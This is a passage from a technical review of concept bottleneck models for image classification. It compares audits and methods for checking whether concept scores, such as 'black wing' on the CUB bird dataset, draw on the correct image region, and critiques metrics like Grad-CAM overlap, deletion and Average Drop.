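| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

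Moving from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. Much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore depended on evidence spread over a wider area. Some of that evidence was legitimate, because a small patch cannot contain the outline of a wing or a pattern that runs across the back. This is why concept accuracy also falls as the patches shrink. The two backbones also differ in more than their receptive fields, so the 29-point drop doesn't measure shortcuts alone.

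The last row shows that joint training, which adds a species loss, raised the species accuracy of the scores from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Using small patches did not prevent this, because a patch can contain a feature that identifies the species without being evidence for the named concept.

Shared features can let in species information too. In an ordinary CBM, a concept score is the product of a concept's weights w and the image's features g:

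$$w_i^\top g = \|w_i\|\, \|g\| \cos\theta_i$$

Doubling the length of g doubles every concept score, whichever concepts are visible. In a separate experiment, Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths of both vectors. Concept accuracy stayed near 82%, but species accuracy dropped from 39.8% to 3.4%, so the lengths had evidently helped to separate species. The template uses cosine similarity, which removes this effect from every version, but it also needs separate vectors for each concept. When all concepts shared one vector at each position, concept accuracy with 33-pixel patches fell to 77.2%.

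The audit's fully constrained model uses 33-pixel patches, separate concept vectors, cosine scores and no species loss. Its scores gave 42.8%, near the 37.5% that the workers' answers supported, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the scores contain about as much species information as the concepts themselves. But the comparison is loose, because the model trained on class-level labels while the 37.5% comes from per-image labels. When the same model trained on per-image labels, its scores gave only 25.2%. The researchers place both results in a band around 37% but don't say how wide the band is.

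### The head as a stand-in for other parts

Limiting the receptive field also makes grounding easier to check. Each score in the constrained model comes from a single patch, so a researcher can trace it exactly without relying on a saliency map that might be wrong.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch fell within about 34 pixels of the marked body part. They included a concept only if it was present and correctly predicted, the body part was visible, and the worker who labelled the concept was fairly certain. This left about 68,000 image-concept pairs for the model with class-level labels and 77,000 for the one with per-image labels.

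| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All parts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With class-level labels, the model located the head reliably but seldom the body. The patches it used for body, wing and tail concepts were mostly on the head, so the high figure for head concepts may partly reflect a general bias toward the head. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so the results for tails and legs are no better than picking a random point.

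This happens because of the training labels. Suppose every photograph of a crow has the label "black tail", including those in which the tail is hidden. When the tail is hidden, a patch showing the crow's head can still predict the label. Since the model may take its score from any patch, it does better by using the head. Limiting the patch size restricts how much of the image a score can use, but the labels determine which patch is most useful. The limit can therefore make poor grounding visible, but it doesn't prevent it.

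Per-image labels weaken this shortcut, because "black tail" is then more often absent when the tail is hidden. This supports the suggestion by Furby and colleagues that labels for each image would improve grounding, but the overall figure rose only from 0.42 to 0.48. A stricter test measured how often the patch was closer to the correct part than to another part with the same kind of attribute, such as one that can also be black. This happened 51.9% of the time for the model trained on class-level labels and 56.9% for the one trained on per-image labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

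### Blurring the relevant part

A patch's position shows where a score comes from only in models with local features, whereas blurring part of the image works for any model. For each concept that was present, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part it describes and measured how far the score fell. They repeated this with an unrelated part and with a random area. Both models in the table were trained on class-level labels. The last two rows follow from the differences the audit reports.

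| Area blurred | Drop in constrained model | Drop in concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Part named by the concept | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The figures 0.437 and 0.034 are on different scales, so their ratio of about thirteen does not measure how much more sensitive one model is than the other. The constrained model's scores are cosine similarities between −1 and 1, while the concept embedding model's are probabilities between 0 and 1. Probabilities near 1 also change little when the evidence changes. If a logit falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. The models also differed in their backbones, their crops and the image-concept pairs used to test them.

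Comparisons within each column are safer. In the concept embedding model, blurring the named part lowered the score by only a tenth more than blurring an unrelated part. Raman and colleagues had found almost the same pattern with black masks. Blurring the named part hardly changed the scores, yet the model switched to a different species in 19.4% of cases. A user would learn almost nothing from the scores about why the prediction had changed. However, the audit gives no switching rate for the other blurred areas, so some of the switches may simply be due to damage to the picture.

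In the constrained model, blurring a concept's own part lowered its score more than blurring an unrelated part, but the drop for unrelated parts was still large, at 0.284. The head again accounts for much of this result. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135. The scores therefore depend on local evidence, but for many concepts that evidence comes from the wrong part.

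### Where the findings apply

The audit covers only CUB, and the severity of the head shortcut depends on that dataset's species-wide labels. Knee X-rays are labelled image by image, so the results don't transfer to them directly. Noise in CUB's per-image labels also makes it hard to separate a model's faults from the workers' mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem by generating pictures of robots with known body parts and a known classification rule. They can then add label errors or remove concepts in controlled amounts.

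Saralajew and colleagues also did not test interventions, so they have not shown how much poor grounding undermines corrections in practice. Concept embedding models respond well to true corrections in their designers' experiments, so a failed grounding test does not imply that corrections will fail on average. Saralajew and colleagues accept Espinosa Zarlenga's point that some leakage can be benign, but they want its source identified before anyone credits the accuracy to the concepts.

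None of the audited models had unsupervised concepts, and some of the tests would be easier than others to extend to models that do. A probe requires only the exposed scores and the species labels, so researchers could measure the bypass gap of LCBM or CBM-AUC without naming any units. For the keypoint and blurring tests, researchers need to know which body part a score should depend on. If a unit is unlabelled, they must first propose what it means and where to look for it. If the unit then fails the test, it may be poorly grounded, or the proposed meaning may be wrong.

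## Training concepts to use the right image region with few labels

The CUB audit used the marked body parts only for testing. Researchers can also use location in training, so that a score for "black wing" comes from the wing. Marking parts by hand takes time, so several methods get the location from a pretrained network or a handful of marked images. Most of them train a map along with the score, which makes their results harder to interpret because the map can peak on the wing while the score still depends on the head.

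### Labelling some of the images

In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues train a concept embedding model with concept labels for only some of the images. Every image still has a class label.

For an image without concept labels, the method finds the most similar labelled images by the cosine distance between image encoder features. It then averages their concept labels to get provisional labels, weighting each image by one over its distance. Suppose the two closest images are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and only the closer one has the label "brown wing". The weights are 10 and 3.33, or 75% and 25% of the total, so the provisional label for "brown wing" is 0.75.

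Provisional labels contain no information about where the concept is. The method therefore compares each concept's embedding $\hat{c}_i$ with the image features V at every position, which gives a heatmap, and averages the heatmap:

$$H_{p,q,i} = \frac{\hat{c}_i \cdot V_{p,q}}{\|\hat{c}_i\|\,\|V_{p,q}\|}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{p,q} H_{p,q,i}$$

A threshold turns the average $s_i$ into a second yes/no label, and an alignment loss penalises disagreement between the two labels. Training adds this loss to the concept loss on the labelled images and the class loss on all images.

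However, averaging a heatmap discards location. A heatmap with high values on the wing has the same average as one with the same values on the head, so the alignment loss is the same for both. The model also computes the concept score from a summary of the whole image rather than from the heatmap.

The table gives concept accuracy followed by class accuracy, in percent. The blood-cell and skin-lesion datasets have five classes each, so their first row uses five labelled images.

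| Images with concept labels | CUB | AwA2 | Blood cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per class | 89.0 / 66.7 | 85.1 / 89.0 | 91.5 / 99.1 | 66.6 / 66.8 |
| 5% | 90.0 / 67.4 | 95.4 / 89.4 | 93.5 / 99.6 | 71.0 / 68.8 |
| 10% | 90.9 / 67.7 | 96.5 / 89.8 | 94.0 / 99.7 | 73.7 / 70.1 |
| 15% | 91.5 / 68.4 | 96.8 / 90.5 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 73.9 / 72.6 |
| 20% | 92.1 / 70.1 | 96.8 / 90.4 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 76.5 / 74.6 |
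| All (concept embedding model) | 96.4 / 79.8 | 95.9 / 87.0 | 95.3 / 99.7 | 77.2 / 75.9 |

With a tenth of the images labelled, the semi-supervised model's concept accuracy was on average 2.4 points below the fully labelled model's, but its species accuracy on CUB was 12 points lower. A label-free CBM was more accurate on CUB than the semi-supervised model at any of these shares of labelled images.

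CUB and AwA2 are also poor tests of whether the method saves labels, because their concept labels are normally assigned to each class rather than each image. With one labelled photograph of each bird species, a program could fill in the missing labels of every other training photograph exactly by looking up its species. The results on blood cells and skin lesions are more informative because those images are labelled individually. With a fifth of the images labelled, concept accuracy on both was within a percentage point of the accuracy with full labelling. With only five labelled images, it was 91.5% on blood cells, compared with 70.3% for a concept embedding model that used the same provisional labels without the alignment loss.

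The heatmap labels seem to account for most of this gain. On CUB with a tenth of the images labelled, leaving them out lowered concept accuracy from 90.9% to 80.6%, while leaving out the provisional labels made almost no difference.

The evidence that the concepts use the right image region is much weaker. Hu and colleagues show heatmaps for photographs, including one of a savannah sparrow in which the highlighted areas seem to match the tail, underparts and wing. They did not compare the heatmaps with the body-part locations marked in CUB.

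### Taking the location from CLIP

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses no human concept labels. GPT-4o generates concepts that combine an attribute with a part, such as "black beak". The method then cuts each image into a 7 by 7 grid of overlapping patches, and CLIP scores every patch against every concept.

Each concept also has a prototype, a learned vector meant to represent what the concept looks like. For each patch of a bird photograph, the method keeps the seven concepts with the highest CLIP scores and blends their prototypes, giving more weight to those that resemble the patch's features. Training an auxiliary classifier to predict the class from the average of these blends encourages each prototype to resemble the features of patches where CLIP detects its concept.

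A location loss then connects the prototypes to the concept scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features, averaged over the N positions in the grid, so it splits into one contribution per position. With $F_u$ for the features at position u and $w_k$ for concept k's weights, the contribution is

$$V_{k,u} = \frac{1}{N}\, w_k \cdot F_u$$

These contributions add up to the concept score, apart from a constant. The loss makes their distribution over the grid match the distribution of similarities between the features and the prototype. If the "black beak" prototype is most similar to the patch showing the beak, most of the "black beak" score should come from that patch.

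#### Inclusion, overlap and deletion

Jeon and colleagues used points and boxes to mark the relevant parts in 300 images from each of three datasets and the lesions in 100 skin images. They made Grad-CAM maps for concepts that GPT-4o judged to be present, and kept the region where each map was at least half its peak value. Inclusion is the share of concepts for which this region contains the marked point. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the region and the box divided by their combined area. They also measured how much of the box the region covers.

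The deletion test measured how far the concept score fell when the box was blacked out. The table compares the new model with a label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to decide which concepts are present. The first three measures are percentages, and the last column runs from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Model | Inclusion | IoU | Box covered | Score drop after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
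| CUB | Label-free CBM | 65.3 | 28.3 | 37.6 | 0.110 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 53.8 | 22.7 | 30.6 | 0.086 |
| CUB | Locality-aware CBM | 72.4 | 29.7 | 51.2 | 0.177 |
| ImageNet animals | Label-free CBM | 56.9 | 26.3 | 40.8 | 0.059 |
| ImageNet animals | VLG-CBM | 54.8 | 23.8 | 40.5 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet animals | Locality-aware CBM | 82.4 | 28.6 | 70.1 | 0.098 |
| Cars | Label-free CBM | 38.3 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 0.037 |
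| Cars | VLG-CBM | 20.9 | 11.7 | 16.1 | 0.073 |
| Cars | Locality-aware CBM | 71.6 | 30.4 | 53.2 | 0.156 |
| Skin disease | Label-free CBM | 86.6 | 35.3 | 46.0 | 0.164 |
| Skin disease | VLG-CBM | 64.8 | 22.1 | 26.5 | 0.104 |
| Skin disease | Locality-aware CBM | 84.6 | 36.9 | 49.9 | 0.273 |

Some of the improvement in map scores comes from larger highlighted areas. On ImageNet animals, inclusion rose by 25 points over the label-free CBM and coverage of the box by 29, but IoU, which penalises excess area, rose by only two. Judging by the averages, the highlighted area was about twice the size of the box in the new model and about the same size in the label-free CBM. On cars, IoU also rose substantially, so the maps there were more precise.

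Deleting a concept's image region had surprisingly little effect on the concept's score. On CUB, the label-free CBM kept 87% of the score, VLG-CBM kept 90%, and the locality-aware model still kept 79%. The locality-aware model's average score fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.68, so it would usually still predict that the deleted feature was present. On ImageNet animals, the two older models kept 94% and 99%, and the locality-aware model kept 88%.

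Jeon and colleagues did not test deleting an unrelated region, so a black rectangle anywhere in the image might have caused part of each drop. In Saralajew and colleagues' audit, blurring an unrelated part also lowered the constrained model's scores considerably. The new model also trained its whole backbone, while the older models trained only linear layers on top of an already trained one. The ablations vary the patch size and the number of concepts kept per patch but never remove the location loss, so its contribution is unknown.

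#### How well CLIP knows where a concept is

CLIP's score for a part may depend little on whether the part is visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs of the same class with a part visible and with it hidden. On CUB, CLIP's average score for the part was 15.58 when visible and 15.61 when hidden, compared with 12.73 for a class that lacks the concept. In half of the comparisons, the photographs with the part hidden scored higher. CLIP's scores therefore depended far more on the class than on whether the part was visible, although the hidden-part photographs included more close-ups, which may have raised their scores.

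Scoring small patches should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it, since a single patch can still be enough to identify the species. When Jeon and colleagues took the ten prototypes most similar to the patch around a marked part, at least one named the right part in 66% of cases for birds and 84% for cars.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to correct CLIP by giving more weight to the attention heads whose maps overlapped with masks of the concept, which mark the pixels belonging to an object or part. On CUB, this raised the AUC for detecting whether a part was visible from 0.485 to only 0.533, where guessing gives 0.5.

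### A map for every concept inside the model

Both methods above produce a map alongside the concept score. In *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the maps are used to calculate the scores. The main model uses CLIP's image encoder, which returns one list of features for each patch and another that summarises the whole image. A 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear formula at every position, turns the patch features into one map per concept. The model also compares the image summary with a vector for each concept. A cross-attention module combines the maps with these similarities to produce the concept scores, and a linear head predicts the class from them. Summing the concept maps, each multiplied by the head's weight for that concept and a given class, produces a map for the class.

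The summary describes the whole image, so a "tail" score can depend on other parts of the image even if the "tail" map shows only the tail. The patch features come from a transformer, which exchanges information between patches, so a value at the tail's position can also reflect other parts of the animal.

Training can use four losses:

- **Class loss.** This is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong class.
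- **Concept loss.** This measures the difference between the concept scores and the human labels, after a softmax has turned each list into shares that add up to 1.
- **Entropy loss.** At each position, this rewards a map value that stands out for one or a few concepts. If two concepts have shares of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47 bits.
- **Contrastive loss.** This optional term pulls together the concept scores of images from the same class. The default model leaves it out.

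None of them uses the correct location. The entropy loss favours different maps for different concepts, but it would be just as low if the maps for "tail" and "horn" were swapped. Only the concept labels and the pretrained features can connect a map to the right part.

#### Results where masks exist

Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 images in ten classes with labels and masks for 18 attributes. With B for the highlighted area and M for the mask, their overlap measures are

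$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2|B \cap M|}{|B| + |M|}, \qquad \text{Compact IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B|}$$

If a map highlights 40 pixels, the mask has 60 and they share 20, IoU is 0.25, Dice is 0.4 and compact IoU is 0.5. Compact IoU favours small highlighted areas, since a single highlighted pixel inside the mask would score 1. The researchers also multiplied every overlap score by the model's classification accuracy, which gives accurate models an advantage unrelated to their maps.

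The table gives the concept-level results in percent. CSS is an earlier CBM built on CLIP. Its maps and those of the post-hoc CBMs come from Grad-CAM.

| Model | IoU | Dice | Compact IoU | Average Drop | Average Increase | Average Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, ResNet50 | 6.16 | 9.90 | 21.61 | 0.62 | 46.73 | 0.67 |
| Post-hoc CBM, vision transformer | 4.65 | 7.34 | 13.87 | 0.55 | 65.38 | 9.69 |
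| CSS | 17.13 | 25.76 | 39.32 | 7.30 | 34.28 | 10.53 |
| SL-CBM | 16.21 | 24.44 | 44.57 | 3.65 | 47.87 | 13.36 |

Zhang and colleagues write that SL-CBM surpasses the other methods when masks are available, but CSS scored slightly higher on IoU and Dice, and SL-CBM led only on the measure that favours small areas. SL-CBM's class maps had the highest IoU of the four models, but it was only 0.14%, so either the maps almost entirely missed the objects or the cut-off for highlighting was unsuitable. SL-CBM improved most clearly on accuracy, scoring 90.2% on concepts and 99.1% on classes, compared with 85.7% and 98.7% for CSS.

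#### Scoring a map when there are no masks

The last three columns require no masks. The researcher dims each pixel according to the map, so that only highlighted areas remain clearly visible, and runs the model again. If y is the class probability for the full image and o the probability for the dimmed one, then

$$\text{Average Drop} = 100 \times \text{mean}\,\frac{\max(0,\, y - o)}{y}, \qquad \text{Average Gain} = 100 \times \text{mean}\,\frac{\max(0,\, o - y)}{1 - y}$$

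Suppose the model assigns the full image a probability of 0.8. If the dimmed image gets 0.6, the drop is 25% and the gain is zero. If it gets 0.9, the drop is zero and the gain is 0.1/0.2 = 50%. Average Increase measures how often the probability rises by any amount. Work outside concept models also uses these measures, for example *JAFAR* (2025), a method for sharpening image features.

A map that keeps almost the whole image can score very well on Average Drop and Average Increase. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrates this with Fake-CAM, a map that removes only one corner pixel. In one comparison, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% and an Average Increase of 45.5%, while Grad-CAM had 66.4% and 5.9%. Fake-CAM would score poorly on Average Gain, because removing one pixel hardly raises the probability. The post-hoc CBM with a ResNet50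 backbone has a similar pattern in the table above, with a tiny drop, frequent increases and almost no gain, so its low drop is not evidence of a good map.

SL-CBM had the highest gain on both RIVAL-10 and CUB (10.6% on CUB, compared with 9.0% for CSS). But a map of the whole bird can raise the class probability by removing the background, whichever concept the map is supposed to show. A map showing only the tail should usually lower that probability, because it hides the rest of the bird. SL-CBM's concept maps caused a drop of only 3.65%, almost the same as its class maps, which suggests the concept maps left much more than one part visible. Zhang and colleagues observe that the maps cover larger regions without the contrastive loss.

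The researchers also define a better test for a concept map: after masking, the map's own concept should have the highest score. The main results do not include how often this happened. In interventions on CUB, correcting the concepts improved SL-CBM but made CSS and the post-hoc CBM worse. This suggests that SL-CBM's head uses the concepts sensibly, but not that the concept scores come from the right parts of the image.

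### Marking a few parts or cutting them out

Annotators can also mark the location directly. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) gives each of 12 bird parts its own attention map over features from DINOv3, a frozen vision transformer. A concept such as "black wing" can use only the features that the wing's map collects. During training, an alignment loss pulls the centre of each map towards the marked position of its part.

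Without this loss, the peak of a map fell within one patch of the correct part only 8.0% of the time, even though every concept was already tied to a named part. Species accuracy was 86.4%. Marking the parts on 27 photographs, which takes at most 324 points at 12 parts per photograph, raised these figures to 52.8% and 88.5%. Marking all 5,394 training photographs raised them to 70.4% and 88.9%.

This is very little labelling for location, but the model still trains on 312 concept labels per photograph, or nearly 1.7 million in total. Better maps did not stop leakage either. When Ramachandram randomly corrupted half the concepts, the jointly trained model lost almost no accuracy, so its concept scores contained information about the species beyond the yes/no labels.

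Cutting the parts out of the image gives a stronger guarantee that each concept uses the right region. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation network to separate an image into parts, such as the hair, lips, nose and skin of a face. The model processes each part with everything else blacked out, matches it to learned example images, and takes the part's concepts from the closest one. The colour of the hair therefore cannot directly affect which example the model selects for the lips. The segmentation network still processes the whole image, so the shape of a cut-out could carry some information from outside the part.

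Users can also inspect the example images and correct their labels. In one experiment, Colamonaco and colleagues gave 30% of the handwritten threes and fours wrong concept labels during training. Correcting the labels of the affected examples after training raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. On faces, the model predicted 78.5% of concepts correctly, compared with 81.3% for a CBM. On CUB it matched the CBM (90.0% against 89.9%), but the researchers treated the whole photograph as one part, so a wing concept could still depend on the head.

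The table lists the supervision each method needs. All five use class labels for every training image.

| Method | Human concept labels | Source of location |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised CBM | 3% to 20% of images on CUB | Features from an image encoder |
| Locality-aware CBM | None | CLIP scores for patches |
| SL-CBM | Every image | CLIP's patch features on RIVAL-10, ResNet18 features on CUB |
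| Part-factorised CBM | Every image | DINOv3 features and marked parts on at least 27 images |
| Prototype-grounded model | Every image | Masks for digits and faces, a pretrained segmentation model for objects, nothing for birds |

SL-CBM uses masks only for testing. The locality-aware CBM replaces human concept labels with concepts listed by GPT-4o and scores from CLIP, both of which were themselves trained on large amounts of data.

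### A better map or better grounding

Any backbone with a wide receptive field, such as a ResNet50, could detect a crow's black head and copy that information to the wing's position in its feature grid. If it does, and the "black wing" score uses only the features at that position, the score's map will peak on the wing and pass any test of inclusion, overlap or pointing. But changing the head would still change the score, and hiding the wing might not.

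The location loss in the locality-aware CBM trains almost the same quantity that the Grad-CAM tests measure. Ramachandram likewise tests the attention maps that his alignment loss trains. Such tests show that the training carries over to new images, but they don't show which pixels the concept scores depend on.

Grad-CAM can also highlight areas that the network cannot use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes a network that cannot use the bottom 24% of an image. Every Grad-CAM-style method in the experiment except HiResCAM still highlighted part of that area. Grad-CAM makes this error because it averages gradients over all positions, including those with no influence. The error cannot arise for the concept scores in the locality-aware CBM, since their gradient at the last layer is the same at every position. The mixing of information in earlier layers remains a problem.

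Deletion tests avoid both difficulties because they change the pixels and measure the effect on the score, but their results sometimes disagree with the maps. On cars, the label-free CBM's maps had much higher inclusion than VLG-CBM's (38% compared with 21%), but deleting the named part lowered the label-free CBM's scores only half as much. On skin disease, the label-free CBM had slightly higher inclusion than the locality-aware CBM, but its scores fell much less after deletion.

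The locality-aware CBM had the largest drop on all four datasets, which is the best evidence here that training on location changed what the scores depend on. To confirm this, researchers would need to black out an unrelated area of the same size in the same images and compare the two drops, and also train an otherwise identical model without the location loss.
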